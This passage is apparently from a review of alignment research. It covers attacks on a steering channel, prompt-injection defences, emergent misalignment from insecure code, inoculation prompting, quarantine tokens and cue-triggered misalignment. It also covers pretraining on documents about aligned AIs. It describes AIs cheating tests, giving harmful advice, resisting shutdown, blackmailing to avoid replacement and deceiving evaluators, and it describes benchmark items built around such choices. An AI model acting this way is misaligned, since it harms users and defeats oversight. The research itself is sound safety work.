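| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 (92%) | 2 of 37 | 1.06 (81%) |
| Mancelle-3B, one-sentence description | 1.16 | 1.02 (88%) | 1 of 33 | 0.97 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 (26%) | 37 of 39 | 0.56 (45%) |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 (19%) | 36 of 38 | 0.41 (34%) |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering prompts | 1.66 | 1.41 (85%) | 21 of 47 | 0.56 (33%) |

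Before the attacks, prompting steered Qwen and SmolLM3 about as strongly as the channel steered Mancelle. The prompt search then brought both back to roughly the level of unsteered replies, about 0.29. Qwen and SmolLM3 do write better than Mancelle. With prompt steering, they scored 1.70 and 1.62 on a combined measure of fluency and relevance, also out of 2, compared with 1.19 for Mancelle with units from examples. Each was trained on more than 20 times as much text as Mancelle.

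These results apply to Mancelle at full steering strength, where the chosen units replace the predicted ones, leaving attackers little chance to influence the signal. At lower strengths, the predicted units still affect the signal, and they depend on the text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate them, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals. Partial steering was also weak, with a concept score of only 0.57 at two-thirds of full strength using units from examples, compared with 0.27 without steering. In practice, the protection comes from replacing the predicted units completely.

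The models in the table differ in training data as well as design. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary model with 399 million parameters on the same data as Mancelle-400M, which has 412 million. After each of four attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50 with units from examples, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method.

Under attack, the ordinary model kept about the same share of its starting score as Mancelle-400M, but it started lower. The two methods that kept its replies fluent, prompting and fine-tuning for each concept, started at 0.76 and 0.93, compared with 1.51 for Mancelle-400M. So at this size, the experiment shows that the channel steers more strongly, but not that it loses a smaller share of its effect under attack. The comparison also lacked the strongest rival from the larger size, a model fine-tuned to follow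 steering prompts.

### Adding control after pretraining

The rival version of Pythia in the table's last row is the best argument against building control into pretraining. Mancelle was post-trained on about 361,000 conversations whose replies another model had written around a random concept. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the same conversations, with an instruction in the prompt naming the concept, so Pythia learned to follow such instructions only in post-training and through its ordinary input. Before any attack, Pythia could be steered more strongly than Mancelle. After the prompt search, its score had fallen by a larger share than Mancelle's but was still higher, at 1.41 against 1.23.

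A developer who expects only simple attempts to override the steering might reasonably choose Pythia's method. But it lost 21 of 47 concepts against the trained attacker, which needed only text and replies. The comparison also somewhat favors Pythia, because it received the same kind of instruction in training and testing. Mancelle was trained on units taken from finished replies but tested on units computed from a concept.

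Another version of Pythia received a short list of Mancelle's own units in its prompt. It kept 73% of its score under the prompt search and 36% under the numerical attack, so the vocabulary alone can't explain Mancelle's resistance. That resistance could still come from having a second input or from using it throughout pretraining. To tell which, researchers would have to add the same second input to a finished base model and train that model on the same units.

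Other researchers have added different forms of separation after pretraining, with mixed results. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model represents words that belong to data. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. For data tokens, ASIDE takes these numbers two at a time and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), a quarter turn. The same word is therefore represented differently in an instruction than in a document. The surrounding software labels which tokens are data, so nothing written in a document can change its status.

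Zverev and colleagues applied this to existing base models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then tested whether the models followed an unrelated instruction when it was placed in the instructions but not when it was placed in the data. The models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher on this test than the same models fine-tuned with ordinary markers around the data. Averaged over the models, the success rate of prompt injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

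Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, came closer to Mancelle's design. Li froze the weights of a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, and added layers that read the developer's standing instructions through cross-attention. On a test of following such instructions over several turns, this model scored 58.6%, a version with equally many added parameters but no such connection scored 42.3%, and the original assistant scored 60.8%. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behavior succeeded 25% of the time against the model with the connection, 38% against the version without it, and 10% against the original. The connection thus seems to have offset only part of the damage from fine-tuning. Li trained each version once, on a single general-purpose dataset, and warns that the method is not a hard security boundary.

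Late separation can clearly help, but it left large gaps in these experiments. Neither experiment used Mancelle's tests, so they don't show that a channel built in from the start would close those gaps.

Mancelle also separates less than the comparison with databases suggests. Its channel describes the content of the coming text. The user's request still goes into the ordinary text input, along with any document the user wants it to read, and the channel doesn't indicate which of the two to obey. A hidden instruction in a CV might therefore work on Mancelle as it does on other models, unless the steering happened to rule out the requested response. Zverev and colleagues point out that such roles are difficult to teach in pretraining because web text doesn't come with labels identifying instructions. Mancelle avoids this difficulty because software can compute features for any text, but the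 features don't indicate which text has authority.

### Costs and weak points

Mancelle's general ability is slightly lower than Pythia's. On a combined score for six tests, Mancelle-3B got 0.317 and Pythia, fine-tuned on the same conversations except the steered ones, got 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to training Mancelle-3B on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times.

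Repetition doesn't explain the wider gap at the smaller size, where Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221 after training on the same documents. The number of parameters used for the encoder doesn't explain it either, since an ordinary model with 286 million parameters, identical to Mancelle-400M without the encoder and its connections, scored 0.213. Perhaps the model comes to depend on accurate features in training and does worse when it has to rely on its own guesses, much as Higuchi and colleagues' models did poorly with short prompts once their detailed labels were gone. If so, making a model steerable worsens its performance even when nobody steers it.

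Labelling also takes a lot of compute. Running Gemma over the text used 5–10% of the compute budget for Mancelle-3B, and the share was that low only because the model trained on each labelled document many times. For a model that sees each document once, as large models mostly do, the researchers estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining. Binary labels from a small classifier would take much less.

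The channel protects against attacks made through text, but much less against someone who can change the model's internals. Mancelle adds extra vectors for each input token in 14 of its layers. When the numerical attack could set these vectors freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The researchers also tried subtracting a concept's direction from the activations, the reverse of activation steering. When they computed the direction from average activations, this removed up to 39% of Mancelle's concept score without reducing fluency by more than a fifth, compared with 11% for prompted Qwen and 16% for prompted SmolLM3. Like control tokens, the channel therefore makes most sense for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers.

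When the researchers steered the model by describing a concept it should avoid, the model wrote about that concept more. Reversing the units for the concept worked well, so the fault lies in translating sentences into units. Users would need to know about this flaw.

### A broad vocabulary instead of chosen values

Castillo and colleagues use hundreds of units mainly because developers can't foresee everything that people will want to control. If a model learns a few hand-picked labels in pretraining, a developer who later needs another has to start pretraining again. With a broad vocabulary, the developer can combine existing units to reach a new target and doesn't have to commit the model to one set of values beforehand. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model, also has built-in concept controls, which the company presents as a replacement for thousands of safety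 training examples.

The vocabulary still limits what users can ask for. It contains only concepts that the autoencoder found in Gemma's activations, and favors those that best covered one collection of educational web pages. A quality that rarely appears in those pages may have no unit. The experiments mostly concerned subject matter, which features capture well. These scores don't show whether the channel can keep a model honest, or keep it refusing dangerous requests, under the same attacks.

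Keeping the model uncommitted also means that the training text determines its default behavior. Without steering, Mancelle predicts its units from the preceding text, so an abusive conversation will tend to produce units for more abuse. Castillo and colleagues' method does not prevent this, but a developer could use the channel for control and also train on documents that make good behavior more likely. Doing both would take more resources than doing either alone.

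## Confining bad behavior to a marked context

Labels and control channels in pretraining can't keep out flaws that enter through post-training data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 solutions to Python problems, and most of them cheat by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training on them teaches the model both Python and cheating. Discarding the cheating solutions would leave few examples, and a filter would miss some anyway. The developer could keep every example but train on the flawed ones in a marked context, hoping that the skill will spread to all contexts and the flaw will stay in the marked one.

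### How a narrow flaw spreads

Flaws in post-training data on one subject can cause bad behavior on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

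The same insecure code had no comparable effect when users in the training examples asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent matters more than the code. An assistant that slips security holes into someone's program looks malicious, and training on its answers makes malice more likely elsewhere.

Base models have the same weakness. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their test questions inside a small web application. In that setting, it often gave misaligned answers, and did so more often than the post-trained version. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on assistant training, and developers might be able to reduce it in the base model.

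### Inoculation prompting

If a request for insecure code makes the code harmless to learn from, developers can add such requests to the training data themselves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in front of every training example and left it out when they tested the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. In another, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. The model still wrote insecure code, because the instruction described malice in general rather than insecure code.

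Tan and colleagues explain the effect by surprise. An instruction that already evokes the trait makes the training examples more probable, which leaves less for training to change. In the simplest case, the model chooses between a flawed reply with probability p and a sound one. A training step on a flawed example raises the log-odds of the flawed reply in proportion to

d(log p) / d(log-odds) = 1 − p

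If the model cheats 1% of the time without an instruction to cheat and 90% with one (invented figures), the instruction cuts the training pressure toward cheating from 0.99 to 0.10. The instruction doesn't make the rest of the example, such as its Python syntax, more predictable, so the model still has to learn those parts.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for this account. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the flaw before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case doesn't fit, because inoculation reduced a Qwen 2 base model's cheating at programming after training even though no instruction had made it cheat beforehand. The method could also be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much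 better at keeping a model from learning to flatter users than the same sentence starting with "Respond".

Part of the benefit may not depend on the instruction's content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training under any fixed prompt can make everything the model learns depend on that prompt, including the traits the developer wants. In some of their experiments, irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times weakened this dependence and restored the wanted traits, but in most experiments it also restored the unwanted ones.

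Still, the content of the prompt matters. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that described the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. The study compared an ordinary model of 6.9 billion parameters with two whose pretraining data had been chosen to improve their alignment. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, so it worked about equally well with either kind of pretraining.

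But suppressing a flaw doesn't always produce the right behavior. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely corrected those claims.

### Teaching the base model a quarantine token

An inoculation prompt consists of ordinary words, so users' prompts may contain similar ones and accidentally evoke the bad behavior. A new token would avoid this problem, but a token without a meaning does not evoke the behavior at all. When Tan and colleagues used an arbitrary string as the inoculation prompt, it gave no protection.

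They also found that a model can learn the necessary association beforehand. They first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, moved this preparation into the base model. They worked with the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, in four steps:

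1. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well everywhere else. To limit forgetting, they mixed in 300 million tokens of text from its original pretraining.
2. They fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing harmful medical, financial and sports advice, under system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) stating that the model was in quarantine mode.
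4. They tested it without the token.

In one of the documents, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights, and an assistant in quarantine mode recommends rest and ibuprofen. According to a researcher's note, the assistant would immediately send the user to emergency care outside this mode. Other documents cover deception, self-preservation and help for malicious users.

The researchers also made versions of the harmful advice in German, in capitals, in verse and in Shakespearean English, to include a trait worth keeping. The table gives averages over these four versions and the original. The measure of wider misalignment combines six tests, including questions about the model's goals and an offer to help it copy its own weights.

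| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No special midtraining, neutral prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, neutral prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The model in the first row had the same system prompts during the harmful fine-tuning but had not learned a meaning for the quarantine marker. Under a neutral prompt, midtraining more than halved both kinds of misalignment. The writing styles still spread to other subjects. German and Shakespearean English spread about as well as they did with inoculation prompting, while capitals and verse spread less. Nemotron could probably already write in all four styles, so this shows that the method can preserve a choice of style, but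 not that a model can learn a new skill in quarantine.

The content of the documents mattered. The researchers also tried documents in which quarantine mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. On average, these lowered risky advice by only 9 percentage points and wider misalignment by 13. These reductions are still a sizeable share of the benefit, and O'Brien and colleagues can't explain them. They may come from the general effect of fixed prompts that Riché and Warncke describe.

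### Where the quarantine fails

The last three rows of the table show the main weakness. Telling the model in plain words that it was in "quarantine mode" brought risky advice back to the level of the model with no special midtraining, even without the token in the prompt. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the same words had almost no effect. Training had therefore attached the bad behavior to a range of related prompts, not just those containing the token.

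The method also depended on settings that the researchers had tuned for one 120-billion-parameter model. Midtraining had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter one, it reduced wider misalignment but not risky advice, and documents about harmless behavior worked about as well as documents about harmful behavior.

Using more documents didn't reliably help either. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens did little. 300 million worked best, with rates of 0.26 for risky advice and 0.19 for wider misalignment, but at 1.8 billion the rates rose to 0.38 and 0.26. Language models are poor at learning conditions and negations from documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with too many documents, the examples of misbehavior may outweigh the statement that it belongs only in quarantine.

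Plain inoculation prompting, which needs no special base model, did better than midtraining on risky advice and at preserving the writing styles, and about as well on wider misalignment. Midtraining had a possible advantage only in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded models only for dangerous advice, misalignment stayed near zero outside quarantine in every midtraining run that used the full mixture of documents, but spread outside it in at least one run with inoculation prompting. When they also rewarded models for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better. The midtrained models had partly tied their misbehavior to the formatting, and adding such instructions to a test question made misaligned answers more common.

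For now, this is a weak reason to change how a base model is trained. The comparison is weaker evidence about what a better-designed version could do, especially since only one mixture of documents gave consistent results in reinforcement learning.

Some kind of marker seems to be necessary. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (here, passing tests by cheating) as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The documents didn't confine the cheating to a special context. The model came to defend this view, even in debate. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on programming tests. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents. A prompt giving the same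 message during reinforcement learning kept misalignment low.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice. That would favor a new token, which has no old associations. But Jose and Stastny used a finished assistant, while O'Brien and colleagues used a base model, so the two studies together can't confirm this explanation.

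### Good on tests, bad under a cue

The quarantined model shows *conditional misalignment*, meaning it behaves well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its flawed training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern after three common remedies for emergent misalignment.

Researchers tried diluting flawed data with good data by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, misalignment rose to 22.3% for a model trained on just 20% insecure code. In a similar experiment, they fine-tuned a model on recipes, of which the only poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave harmless answers to a bored user on a road trip, but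 8.7% of its answers to a bored user on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training on good data worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

The remaining remedy was inoculation prompting, where it was harder to predict which cues would trigger the bad behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous personal facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the answer format of the 90 examples, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs. But using that prompt in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite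 instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised the rate, though by less.

Dubiński and colleagues give the same explanation for all these results. Training can reduce loss on flawed examples by changing the model's behavior everywhere or only in contexts that resemble the examples. The remedies mostly undo the change that applies everywhere. Once a cue triggers the remaining bad behavior, it extends across topics, so a fish-related prompt can produce bad advice about money as well as food.

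This weakens any comparison of default behavior that relies on neutral prompts. If a model misbehaves at rate d without a cue and rate t with one, and the cue occurs in a fraction c of real use, its true rate is

(1 − c)d + ct

For the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code, d is at most 0.4% and t is 22.3%. If one question in twenty asked for a Python string, the true rate could be about 1.5%, nearly four times the rate on the standard test. Testing on real prompts helps only if the cue is common enough to appear in the sample. A cue that occurs in one prompt in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000.

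The risk may be smaller in the training that companies do. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment when it used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, and that it has begun to use the method in training Claude. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own attempts and includes its written reasoning, and in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments each of these reduced the problem without eliminating it. After GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong answers that it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when shown the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4%, in an earlier experiment without reasoning, to 3.1%.

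### Other behavior behind a label

The same risk applies, to varying degrees, to other methods that leave bad behavior in a model and rely on a label to contain it. In a model trained with Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" tokens, text typical of the "bad" class can cue bad behavior even if a company removes the "bad" token from every prompt. Maini and colleagues' harm tag is less exposed to this risk because it serves as a warning rather than as permission to misbehave.

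Filtering doesn't fully solve the problem either. A model can't return to behavior it never learned, but filters miss some flawed data, and Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when insecure code made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data. A developer who deliberately puts flawed data behind a marker at least knows where to start looking for cues, while one whose filter missed the same data may not know to look.

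The search should go beyond prompts that look like the marker. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied inoculated Qwen models that gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. For each of many other prompts, they measured how close the model's activations came to those from its inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this closeness had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment the prompt brought back. Similarity of meaning between the prompts, as scored by a separate text model, had a correlation of 0.67. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, similarity of meaning had no predictive value, but closeness of activations still had a correlation of 0.90. Developers could use this measure to choose which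 prompts to test, although it can only rank prompts that somebody has thought of.

Contrasting examples can also help confine a flaw to the marked prompt. Plain inoculation puts every example under the same prompt, so the model never trains on good answers outside it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples without the flaw, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and gave them a variety of ordinary prompts. In all six settings, the resulting models showed the flaw less often than plainly inoculated models when the prompt didn't ask for it, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait.

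Flawed examples mistakenly sorted with the clean ones made the flaw spread considerably more, while clean examples mistakenly placed under the inoculation prompt did little harm. When a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to treat it as flawed.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the flaw to a password by training the model on answers without the flaw whenever the prompt contained a wrong password. After this training, even the most effective wrong password brought out the flaw much less than the right one did. They did not run an automated search for prompts that bring out the flaw without the password. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable set of weights and reports that fewer unexpected cues trigger the flaw.

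## Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues tried to make good behavior the default, rather than confine bad behavior to a marked context. They added descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text so that a base model would predict good behavior from an AI even without steering. For comparison, they trained another model on descriptions of badly behaved AIs. After post-training, this comparison model gave better answers than a model trained on neither kind of description.

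### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Much of what people have written about AI concerns machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A language model learns from this text what AIs are like. If a developer tells the model that it is an AI, it may act like the AIs in its training data. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, because stories and warnings about misaligned AI may help create it.

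Such text would work by changing the model's *alignment prior*, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given persona. A simple way to picture the prior is as a mixture of characters. If k stands for a character that the model might play, then

P(bad act | "you are an AI") = Σₖ P(k | "you are an AI") · P(bad act | k)

Suppose a model gives 30% weight to the persona of a treacherous machine, which misbehaves 90% of the time, and 70% to that of a decent assistant, which misbehaves 10% of the time. The model will misbehave 34% of the time. If different training text cut the machine's weight to 5% and raised the assistant's to 95%, the rate would fall to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show how text about AIs could change a model's behavior without containing any instructions to it.

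### Four models and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and they differed only in what they read about AI:

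- The untreated model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without most of the documents that mention AI. A list of forbidden terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. The flagged midtraining documents included a podcast transcript and a news story about military ethics.
- Two further models read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One got documents about aligned AIs and the other got documents about misaligned AIs.

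Language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, which took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, and the document shows which it takes and why it avoids the other.

The test has the same structure. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI has to design its successor's training. It can train the successor to follow the developers' specification, or to be loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to evaluators to follow the specification. The misaligned option usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The researchers asked the models every question in four layouts and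 with the options in both orders.

Each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts had about 2,800 matching documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45% | 40% |
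| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| With aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents helped far more than filtering out text about AI, and the benefit was just as clear on the textbook questions. Aligned documents worked well with or without the filter. The model trained with both scored 4% on the article questions.

Choosing at random would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the untreated model's 45% suggests that it had little preference either way. It was also the model most influenced by the order of the options. Ordinary web text therefore didn't give this model a strong inclination to misbehave, although the model trained without the discussion of AI did lean toward the aligned option.

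### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT on about 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The researchers tested them both without a system prompt and with one describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

They also trained versions that got the synthetic documents late in training. Some got 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only, and others got the same amount as part of an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions.

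| Documents added | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
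| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the untreated model. Tice and colleagues conclude that late documents give most of the benefit, which would let developers try the method on an existing base model. Midtraining alone gave 81% of the improvement with the system prompt but only 49% without it. Adding the documents after midtraining took about a tenth as many and gave nearly all of the benefit with the system prompt and 91% without it.

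The loss in general ability was small but uncertain. Averaged over seven tests, the untreated model scored 0.49, both late versions scored 0.47, and the model with aligned documents throughout scored 0.45. That model's largest drops were on two reasoning tests, from 0.85 to 0.74 and from 0.66 to 0.55. The model with misaligned documents throughout scored 0.46, so the loss probably has little to do with the good behavior in the documents. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of the loss is due to chance.

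Post-training might have closed much of the 25-point gap if it had targeted the risks in the test, which concerns deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size but greater general ability, chose the misaligned option only 7.7% of the time under the same system prompt, without any special documents about AI.

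### The model that read about misaligned AIs

The model with misaligned documents throughout pretraining had a slightly worse default than the untreated model (51% against 45%), but it was clearly better after the same post-training (21% against 34%). On the textbook questions, the two base models had been equal, but after post-training the rates were 14.5% for the treated model and 31.3% for the untreated one. By the reasoning used earlier for toxic text, a developer choosing between the two models should accept the worse default if more than about a third of uses involve the post-trained model.

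Tice and colleagues suggest that this is the same effect as in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to target in later training. The size of the change gives this explanation some support. Post-training with the system prompt moved the untreated model by 0.47 in log-odds and the model with misaligned documents throughout by 1.36. The two models that got misaligned documents late also moved much further than the untreated one, by 1.03 and 1.32. These comparisons are rough because the prompts for base and post-trained models differed slightly.

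But post-training also moved models with low misalignment rates toward the middle. The model that got aligned documents after midtraining went from 1% misaligned choices to 9% with the system prompt and 15% without it. A model that starts further from the middle will move further whether or not it has a clearer concept of misalignment. This could explain the late versions, which ended well above the untreated model's misalignment rate, but not the model with misaligned documents throughout, which started above that model's rate and ended below it.

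Nobody knows why the harm persisted when the documents were added late but reversed when they were included throughout. The model that had them throughout was also trained on about 11 times as many, so timing, amount or both could explain the difference. If a model needs a lot of text to form a clear concept, the smaller number of documents may have changed how it expected AIs to behave without giving it a concept clear enough for post-training to build on. It may also be harder for post-training to override documents that come just before it.

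In the paper's appendix, the researchers report that the model trained on misaligned documents throughout became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. They found no mistake in their setup that would obviously explain the drop. Because the improvement began before post-training, the model's response to post-training can't fully explain it.

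Even if the effect is real, it doesn't favor bad documents over good ones. The model trained on aligned documents had the better default behavior and was also better after post-training, so it is the better choice under either objective. Its documents may even have taught the same concept as the bad ones, since many describe an AI considering the misaligned action, and why it is tempting, before choosing the aligned one. Sam and colleagues likewise improved both default behavior and steering by rewriting web pages to keep harmful subjects but treat them differently.

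### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which can't do long tasks with tools, and they didn't use RL, which companies now rely on heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the method on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

They made three versions of an ordinary pretrained model. The first trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

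On the two-choice questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned option far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and a test of deception built from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar results on five of the tests. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, while the misaligned-document model did better on difficult dilemmas in fields such as health, law and engineering.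 Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without the documents.

The three versions did not differ significantly on average in tests of the models as agents, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The version with aligned documents did best on two tests, about falsifying logs and colluding with another AI, and worst on one that required checking a long document.

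One of the original researchers replied that the results were more encouraging than they looked. The team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, yet its effect on similar questions survived heavy RL, and some of the agent tests closest to its subject matter did improve. The researcher agreed that agent behavior is harder to change through descriptions. Other kinds of documents may transfer better to agent tasks. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) combined documents about a model's specification with later alignment training and substantially reduced misbehavior in agent tasks.

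### Why might misaligned documents help?

In both studies, training on documents about misaligned AIs sometimes made a model behave better than training on no extra documents. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

The documents might make alignment more *salient*, so that the model notices when a situation calls for honesty or restraint. If so, aligned and misaligned documents should help about equally, and so should documents that describe a dilemma but leave out what the AI did. OpenAI's chat results fit this explanation well, and the researcher who replied to OpenAI also interpreted them this way. Salience alone doesn't explain why misaligned documents worsened answers to the two-choice questions, or why the harm lasted in Tice and colleagues' late versions. Perhaps the model also learns from the documents which option AIs choose, and applies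 this mainly in situations like those they describe.

OpenAI tentatively suggests *sample efficiency* as the explanation. A model that understands misalignment well might need fewer examples to learn good behavior in later training, as the Harvard team argued for toxicity. If so, documents about misaligned AIs should help only after later training begins, and only if that training rewards good behavior. This fits Tice and colleagues' model with misaligned documents throughout, which was slightly worse than the untreated model before post-training and better afterwards. OpenAI's experiment is a poor test of the idea because it had no safety training, where a clearer concept of misalignment should help most. Behavior did improve during RL on every chat test except blackmail, so the models may have learned something useful from reasoning tasks alone.

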